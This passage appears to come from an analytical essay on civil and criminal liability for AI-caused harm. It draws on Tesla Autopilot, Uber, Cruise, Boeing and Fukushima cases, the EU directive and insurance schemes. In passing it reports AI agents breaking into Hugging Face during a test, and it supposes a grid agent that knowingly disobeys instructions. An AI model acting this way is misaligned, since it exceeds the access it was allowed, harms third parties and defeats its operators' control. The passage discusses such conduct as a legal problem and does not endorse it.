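People harmed in a disaster can sue without waiting for a prosecutor or regulator to act. If they win, the firm at fault pays for the damage, and the prospect of paying gives other firms a reason to be careful. A lawsuit can also bring out evidence, because claimants can demand documents from the firm they are suing. But they have to prove their case, and in the United States they can't use the safety investigators' conclusions to do it.

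### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have taken, and caused harm as a result. Families harmed by an AI-caused blackout would find this very hard if they had to explain what went wrong inside the model, because nobody can point to the faulty line in a neural network. They would have a better chance if they challenged the decisions people made about the model, perhaps by showing that the developer skipped tests that its competitors run, or that the grid operator left its engineers no manual fallback.

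In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests that Florida courts apply to a product's design. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

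The second test suits an AI agent better, because few consumers have any expectations about grid software. Different training is a poor choice of alternative design, since the claimant would have to train another model to show that it works. A limit on the commands the agent can send is a much better choice, because an expert could test it on a preserved copy of the agent.

A claimant in a product liability case has to prove a defect, even though lawyers often call this liability "strict". The strictest rule, which American courts apply to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, requires the claimant to prove only that the activity caused the harm. Applied to AI, this rule would close Matthias's responsibility gap as far as money is concerned.

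None of these rules would make the whole $10 billion recoverable. American courts usually reject businesses' negligence claims for lost profits if there was no injury or property damage. They have also limited the liability of electricity companies. A tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the 1977 New York blackout sued the power company, Con Edison. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the state's highest court rejected the claim because the landlord, not the tenant, was Con Edison's customer for the lighting on the stairs. The court said it was concerned about exposing the company to crushing liability.

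### Benavides v. Tesla

The most informative AI case so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which produced the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

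McGee admitted that he had not been looking. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) also records that the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but had neither sounded an alert nor braked. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on this road. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often got Autopilot back afterwards by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again.

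In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. The jury's figures imply total compensatory damages of about $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share, which was $19.5 million to the Benavides estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

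It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states an injured driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. The same rule could stop a grid operator from recovering its own losses from the developer if a jury found the operator mostly to blame.

The families nearly went to trial without the full crash data, their best evidence. Their lawyers began asking for it in May 2023, and Tesla told them that it had never received the full package from the car. In late 2024 the families' experts recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent all of it to Tesla after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) found that Tesla had been negligent but had not wilfully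 withheld the data. Judge Beth Bloom made Tesla pay the resulting costs but refused to punish it by treating Autopilot as defective. Claimants against an AI developer may not be able to recover missing evidence themselves, because the only copy of the logs may be on the developer's servers.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. In its earlier motion to the trial court, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented it. It also said that the families' experts had not named a comparable car with all three features they wanted: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. This last argument depends on requiring all three, since General Motors had been selling a system with the first two since 2017.

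The Chamber of Commerce and its allies also argue that large verdicts act as an "innovation tax" that will lead manufacturers to drop life-saving safety features. That could happen, and Florida law does judge a product by the knowledge available when it was made. But if courts required only the safeguards that competitors already offered, an industry could avoid liability by agreeing, even tacitly, not to add new ones.

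Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages. Florida reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and a state appeals court refused to allow them in a similar Autopilot case in 2025. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argues that punitive damages are unavailable where a manufacturer met industry standards, tried to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. The amount is also in dispute. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, which allows about $128 million if the cap is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, but more than $200 million if it is based on the full $129 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase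 Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

### Suits over chatbot-related deaths

A chatbot is less clearly a product than a car is. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in 2024 after talking to a Character.AI chatbot for months, and his mother sued Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims about the app's design go ahead as product liability claims. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families.

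In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, and seven more suits against the company followed that November. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death and said he had broken its terms of use. Causation is the main difficulty in these cases because a person's own decision comes between the chatbot's words and the death, a problem that would not arise if an AI system caused a blackout.

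### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) resolves several of these questions in the claimant's favour. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the EU's 1985 directive still governs older ones. A family's rights may therefore depend on when the developer released its agent.

The new directive counts software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into its own product is liable for damage caused by defects in it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose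 that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control.

The rules on evidence will probably matter most for AI. Once claimants have made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption is close to the penalty that Judge Bloom thought too drastic for Tesla, although the manufacturer can still rebut it.

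Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity, courts must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely.

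In the blackout case, the regulator's waiver could weaken the families' position. If the test was no longer mandatory for this agent, the developer broke no rule by skipping it, and the families would have to rely on another presumption. But the waiver would not give the developer a defence, because complying with the law excuses a manufacturer only if the law caused the defect, and no law required this developer to skip the test.

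Under EU law, unlike in the Florida case, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him.

The directive's main gap is in the kinds of loss it covers. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. The families of the forty would be well placed to claim, but a factory that lost a week's output would get nothing. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers who say that no one fully understands their models will surely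 try to use this defence.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a deployer that did not make the agent, such as the grid operator, therefore depend mostly on each country's negligence law.

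### When the developer cannot pay

Winning a judgment is no use if the defendant can't pay it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell, and it also weakens the incentive to prevent the disaster. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so

expected liability = probability of disaster × the smaller of loss and assets.

Suppose the developer of the grid agent is worth $4 billion and the chance of the $10 billion blackout is 1% a year. The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. The developer's expected liability is 1% of $4 billion, or $40 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $20 million to the developer. If it cost $30 million a year, a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. A possible loss of $100 billion would give the developer no more reason to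 be careful than a loss of $10 billion, because either would bankrupt it.

The calculation slightly overstates how much liability would make the developer pay. It assumes that the courts hold the developer responsible for everything, but if a jury assigned it a third of the blame, it would owe only $3.3 billion under Florida's rule. It also assumes that the developer is still worth $4 billion after the blackout, but much of a young company's value lies in expected sales, which could disappear overnight. The largest developers could pay a $10 billion judgment, so this problem arises mainly with smaller firms or larger disasters.

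### Insurance, punitive damages and pooled cover

One remedy is to require developers to buy liability insurance. If the grid developer had to insure against the full $10 billion, the premium would reflect the whole risk, and the insurer would want to see test results before setting a price.

At present, few insurers could do this well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperated. Some optimism is to be expected, since the lead author works for an AI insurance company,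 but they also think the worst disasters would need government backing. If a law required full cover today, smaller developers might have to stop operating, but requiring a token amount would change very little.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, proposes another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If courts cannot make a developer pay enough after a disaster, they should make it pay more after smaller accidents that could have become disasters. In the example, the developer escapes liability for $60 million of the yearly expected harm. Suppose the agent causes twenty minor outages for every disaster, so that the chance of a minor outage is 20% a year. If a court added $300 million in punitive damages after each minor outage, the developer's expected yearly liability would rise by 20% of $300 million,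 which is the $60 million it had escaped.

In theory, Weil's proposal restores the incentive exactly, but a court would have to estimate how close a minor outage came to a disaster, and experts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. If the outage did $20 million of damage, the punitive award would be fifteen times that amount, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages are constitutional. Most states also require something like malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement Weil would have them drop.

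Two further problems are harder to fix by changing the law of damages. A near miss hurts nobody, so nobody can sue. And a developer that expects a $300 million bill for a minor outage has a strong reason to hide it when investigators most need reports. A regulator could impose the same amount as a fine, which would need no injured claimant, and reduce it for developers that reported promptly.

The nuclear industry offers a third model. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Each nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, before a small surcharge, in yearly instalments. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond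 that, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do.

The Act also channels claims to the operator's cover, which pays even if a supplier was at fault, so victims need not work out which company to pursue. After a sufficiently serious accident, the operator gives up most of its defences. The scheme has worked quickly on a small scale. After Three Mile Island, insurers soon began paying the living expenses of families who had left the area, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and costs.

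The shared layer is the most attractive part for AI. If six developers each promised $1 billion, their pool would cover the $6 billion that the grid developer could not pay. They would also have good reason to watch each other's safety practices, which they understand better than any insurer. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, an insurer owned by the leading developers. But there are only a few leading developers, compared with roughly ninety-five reactors, so each would have to promise far more. A flaw common to their models could also hit them all at once.

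Channelling is harder to copy. Paying every claim from the developer's cover would spare the families years of argument, but it would leave the grid operator with little financial reason to keep a manual fallback. Letting the fund later recover part of its payments from a careless deployer would restore that incentive. The cap is the least attractive part, because it brings back the judgment-proof problem for losses above the limit. But removing the cap would not ensure that there is enough money to pay every claim. Japan put no limit on the liability of nuclear operators, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 the government still had to finance compensation that the plant's owner could not afford.

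### Compensation funds

Governments and companies have sometimes set up funds after disasters so that victims do not have to go to court. The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran two of the best known, one for victims of the September 11 attacks and one for people who lost income after BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

| | September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (2001–2004) | Gulf Coast Claims Facility (2010–2012) |
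|---|---|---|
| Who paid | US taxpayers, about $7 billion | BP, about $6.2 billion |
| Speed | Congress created it 11 days after the attacks; most families waited until 2003 or 2004 for an award | Opened four months after the explosion and began emergency payments within days |
| Coverage | Deaths and physical injuries; 97% of eligible bereaved families joined | About 220,000 people and businesses, mostly for lost income |
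| Waiver of suits | Claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines and others when they applied | Emergency payments required no waiver; final payments did |

The September 11 fund compensated a very high share of eligible claimants, partly because suing was unattractive. Congress had limited the airlines' liability to their insurance, and the fund's average award for a death was about $2 million. Awards varied widely because they depended largely on the victim's expected earnings. Kenneth Feinberg, who administered the fund, later wrote that equal payments would have been better.

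The BP oil spill fund shows how letting a company pay the administrator can create distrust. In 2011 a federal judge ordered the fund's administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, to stop describing himself as neutral or independent of BP. An audit later found that the fund had underpaid or wrongly rejected about 7,300 claimants, who received a further $64 million. Britain's Post Office caused even more distrust when it ran a compensation scheme for branch managers it had prosecuted on faulty computer evidence.

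Families who waive their right to sue also lose the power to demand documents, and *Benavides* shows how much that power can uncover. After an AI-caused disaster, emergency payments should therefore require no waiver, and the developer should have to give its records to an independent investigator before anyone signs one. An AI fund would also need money. The EU directive lets member states use compensation schemes when the liable firm is insolvent, "preferably not funded by public revenue". That suggests a levy on developers, collected before any disaster.

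### Harm across borders

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The American firm Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India gave its government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York. In 1986 a federal judge sent the case to India, on condition that Union Carbide accept the authority of the Indian courts.

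The Indian government had claimed $3.3 billion, but in 1989 it settled for $470 million without consulting the victims. The settlement assumed about 3,000 deaths, but the claims process later recognised more than 5,000, along with over half a million injuries. That averages less than $1,000 per person. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

Bhopal shows the risk of settling before anyone has counted the injured. It also shows how hard it is to get compensation when the victims are in one country and the parent company's money is in another. An AI developer may be even harder to reach, since it can sell access to a model abroad without owning even an office there. If a foreign manufacturer is out of reach, the EU directive lets victims claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. But a small importer may have far fewer assets than the developer,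 and so may be judgment-proof. Countries without such a rule could require foreign developers to hold insurance or assets locally before connecting an agent to a power grid.

### Why regulators are rarely liable

The official who waived the grid test would almost certainly pay nothing, and the regulator probably wouldn't either. Americans can sue the federal government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but not over a "discretionary function", a decision involving policy judgement.

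Two Supreme Court cases show when the US government can be sued over a regulator's mistakes. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), families sued the Federal Aviation Administration for certifying an airliner whose cabin later caught fire. They lost because the agency's decision to inspect only samples of manufacturers' work was a policy choice about how to use its inspectors. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine said a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data the law required. The Court let that claim proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

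Under federal law, the blackout families' claim would depend on whether the rule made the test compulsory. If it did, the case would resemble *Berkovitz*, but if the regulator could waive the test when it saw fit, the case would be closer to *Varig*. Legislators who want an AI regulator to be answerable in court could therefore write its most important safety checks as duties.

There are decent reasons to protect regulators from lawsuits. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and officials who feared being sued might refuse every application, even for products that save lives. Judges are also badly placed to decide how an agency should spend a limited budget. But the protection leaves a regulator with little financial reason to resist a company that wants a waiver, so other institutions, such as public inquiries and legislatures, have to hold it to account.

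### The Senate debate on AI agents

The break-in at Hugging Face made liability for AI agents a political issue in Washington. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that an agent is a product and that a firm that builds one recklessly should pay when the agent shuts down a hospital's emergency room or a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's planned bill, co-sponsored by the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

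Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst said it must keep innovating. The day before, the White House had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied in effect that voluntary promises were not enough.

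The worry about China is a better argument against slow licensing than against liability. A liability rule doesn't require permission to release a model, and it costs a careful developer little unless something goes wrong. Unpredictable verdicts would add to that cost, as Tesla's supporters argue, but Congress could deal with that by setting clear standards and requiring insurance.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence and product liability law could adapt to AI agents, but he wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the main federal hacking law if an agent carries out a cyberattack. That law allows some private suits but excludes those over negligently designed software. Ohm also proposed strict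 liability for deaths and serious injuries connected with AI cyber incidents.

Hawley's bill would require claimants to prove recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence, so it would help victims only if it added to state law rather than replacing it. Under Ohm's strict liability proposal, victims would not have to prove fault at all, but the proposal might not cover the blackout. The grid operator had authorised the agent to control the network, and a court might well decide that a terrible mistake by an authorised agent is not a cyber incident.

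## Prosecuting individuals and companies

A prosecution can put a person in prison, while a lawsuit can cost a company money that its insurer may pay. A conviction is also a public judgement that someone did wrong, which most settlements avoid. Because these consequences are more serious, a prosecutor has to prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant only has to show that their case is more likely than not to be true.

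### What a prosecutor has to prove

Prosecutors can only charge an offence that existed when the defendant acted. The main AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, rely on civil or administrative fines. After the blackout, prosecutors would therefore probably turn to an older offence such as manslaughter, which covers killing someone without meaning to.

Manslaughter usually requires recklessness or gross negligence. People are reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. They are grossly negligent if they miss a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed, and the lapse is far worse than an ordinary mistake. An engineer who read test results showing that the grid agent sometimes shut down healthy power lines, and launched it anyway, might be reckless. One who never read the results might be grossly negligent or just careless, which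 is usually not a crime. The prosecutor also has to prove that the engineer's conduct caused the deaths, which may be difficult because the grid operator and the regulator made their own decisions between that conduct and the deaths.

A company has no mind, so the law needs a rule about whose fault counts as the company's. In American federal courts, a company is guilty if any employee commits the offence while doing their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law traditionally required proof that someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind" was guilty, which favours large firms because their senior people are furthest from the work. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, the manslaughter case against the ferry company failed because prosecutors could not prove the guilt of anyone senior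 enough.

Britain changed its law in 2007 so that an organisation commits corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it manages its activities causes a death and senior management played a substantial part in the failure. Australia's federal criminal code goes further and lets prosecutors rely on a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence.

An AI agent is not an employee, so even if the grid agent's logs showed that it knew it was disobeying instructions, that knowledge would not count as the developer's. An American prosecutor would still need a guilty person, while a British one could base a case on how the firm was run.

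### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash.

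The report is just as damaging to Uber. The test division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. It trained its drivers to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software made no allowance for them. When the software detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking in case of a false alarm. If it could no longer prevent a collision within its braking limit, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Later tests suggested that the carmaker's emergency braking, which Uber had disabled to avoid radar interference, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

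That left the driver as the last safeguard, although decades of research show that people are very bad at watching automation for rare failures. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the footage, even though the checks they did make had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in under a year. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew to one, partly so that it could run more cars.

The county prosecutor had worked with Uber and passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the neighbouring county's attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The letter gave no reasons, and it came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Polk also recommended further expert work on what the driver could have seen, so the investigation of Vasquez continued after the one into Uber had ended. Stanford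 CIS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith warning that the letter did not exonerate Uber.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the defence said that Vasquez had been looking at work messages on another phone, and that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had left one person alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job had been to watch the road.

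The law of homicide fits a driver much better than a company. Vasquez had a clear duty, and a camera had filmed her neglecting it. At Uber, different people probably made the decisions about braking, crew size and supervision, and each decision had some practical reason. But Arizona law lets prosecutors hold a company liable for conduct that its senior managers recklessly tolerated, so a case against Uber was not obviously hopeless. The public deserved to know why the prosecutor had rejected it.

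### Cruise and the false report

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it pulled towards the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes what the company told the federal road safety regulator. On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees left the dragging out of their summary. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part did not play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left it out, although the regulator required the company to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise sent the full video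 the same day but never corrected the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 they settled the case with a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges and drop them if the firm meets set conditions. Cruise admitted the offence, paid $500,000 and promised three years of cooperation and safety reporting. Other consequences had already harmed the company far more. California had suspended its licence to run driverless cars, its leaders had left and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

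No one was prosecuted for the design choice that let a car move off after hitting someone without first locating that person. A prosecutor would have had to show that engineers knew the risk was unjustifiable, perhaps by comparing it with the danger of leaving a stopped car in traffic. The false report required much less proof. Prosecutors could compare it with the video, Cruise's employees knew about the dragging when they filed it, and no one had to prove that omitting the dragging injured the woman.

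This makes concealment a useful charge, since every other way of establishing the facts depends on honest reports. But a firm that takes a terrible risk and describes it truthfully commits no such offence. After an AI-caused disaster in the United States, the same federal law would cover a false record meant to mislead a federal agency. California's SB 53 also bans certain false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is civil, at up to $1 million per violation.

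### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. This deception had kept the software out of pilots' manuals and training. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with causing the deaths.

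Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator. Prosecutors then put one of them, Mark Forkner, on trial for fraud. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. A company can have good commercial reasons to admit what its employees did, and nobody cross-examines the evidence in a settlement.

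In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although many of the families objected. He wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed, but that he had no power to refuse it. Nearly five years after the first agreement, neither Boeing nor anyone who worked there had been convicted in the case.

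### The Fukushima executives

Japan tried top executives of TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, after a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Three years before the disaster, TEPCO staff had estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, well above the plant's ground level of 10 metres. They based the estimate on a 2002 government earthquake assessment. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime.

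Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a panel of citizens overruled them, as Japanese law allows. In 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged TEPCO's former chairman and two former vice-presidents with professional negligence causing death and injury. The case concerned 44 deaths, mainly of hospital patients who had to evacuate. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It found that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant, which it considered the only sure way to prevent the accident. The High Court agreed in 2023. The former chairman died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final.

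But cheaper measures, such as waterproofing the rooms that held vital electrical equipment, might have been enough. A civil court accepted this in 2022 and ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, though the High Court overturned that judgment in 2025.

Executives at an AI developer could make the same defence. Their staff may have written warnings about many risks, and a court could find that no warning was firm enough to require the executives to stop the launch. Prosecutors would do better to point to a modest precaution that the executives refused, such as a limit on the commands the grid agent could send. Governments can reform regulation before a verdict. Japan had replaced its nuclear regulator, and Congress had tightened aircraft certification, years before either case ended.

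### Investigations of AI companies in 2026

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. As the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* explains, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime in Florida can be as guilty as the person who commits it. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to Schneider (2026) in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*.

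Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Aiding a crime normally requires an intention to help bring it about, and because ChatGPT isn't a person, the state would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had that intention. The state subpoenaed the company's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, a list of ChatGPT staff, and organisation charts from three dates. Those records could identify who was responsible for the policies, but they seem unlikely to reveal anyone who wanted the shooting to happen.

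By September, Uthmeier was seeking new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes, as WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports. That suggests some doubt about how far existing law goes. The state has also brought a civil suit accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General.

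The break-in at Hugging Face raises a similar problem, because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, who thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thought the department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Raj has the better argument on hacking, because even the part of the Act about reckless damage requires the access itself to be intentional. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack, but Kanchwala,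 in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports that the state is looking at consumer protection law.

Manslaughter does not require intent, so a developer would be more exposed to prosecution if an incident killed people. OpenAI called its agents' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", which was a reasonable defence in July 2026. That defence would be much weaker for a developer that ran a similar test with similar safeguards today.

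### Trials without a prior law

Some people think developers should face trial even if they broke no law. In *Holly's basilisk* (2026), Elmore predicts that if a catastrophe persuades the world to halt AI development, the public will turn on those responsible and probably send some of them to prison. Elmore, who campaigns for such a halt, hopes the prospect will frighten people in the industry now. Elmore also argues that the companies have been supplying evidence against themselves by warning of the dangers while building the technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

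Elmore also rejects the excuse that a less careful competitor, or China, would have built the same thing. Thompson's answer to officials who make this excuse applies equally to developers.

The legal obstacle is the principle *nullum crimen sine lege*, or "no crime without a law". It gives people fair warning of what is illegal and stops a government from choosing culprits first and inventing the crime afterwards. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The European Convention on Human Rights does too, except for acts that were already criminal under principles that civilised nations recognise.

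Elmore points out that defendants at Nuremberg relied on the same principle. A charter the Allies wrote in 1945 made it a crime to wage aggressive war, and the defence objected that no law had made individuals punishable for this when Germany invaded its neighbours. The tribunal answered that the principle was one of justice and that letting the attackers go unpunished would be more unjust, since they must have known they were doing wrong, given that Germany had signed a treaty in 1928 renouncing war.

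Nuremberg is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks. Much of what the defendants did was murder, which was a crime everywhere, including in Germany. AI developers work openly, often with their governments' encouragement, and informed people disagree about how dangerous their work is, so a tribunal would find it harder to say that they must have known it was wrong. The trials of East Germany's leaders in the 1990s for the killing of people who tried to cross the border may be a better guide. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions in 2001, partly because East Germany's own laws had protected the right to life, though its leaders ignored them.

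Prosecutors after an AI-caused disaster should likewise start with the laws that already existed. Executives' public warnings could help prove recklessness, although a general statement about extinction does not show that anyone knew a particular agent might black out a city. Internal test results would be much stronger evidence. If prosecutors used public warnings this way, executives would also learn to stop giving them.

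Legislators who want trials can avoid this problem by creating the offence now. They could, for example, make it a crime to connect an AI agent to a power grid before it has passed a specified test. Such rules have led to a conviction before. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, a jury convicted Don Blankenship, former chief executive of the mine's owner, of conspiring to break mine safety standards. He served a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of charges based on false statements, so concealment is not always easier to prove.

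### Evidence on deterrence

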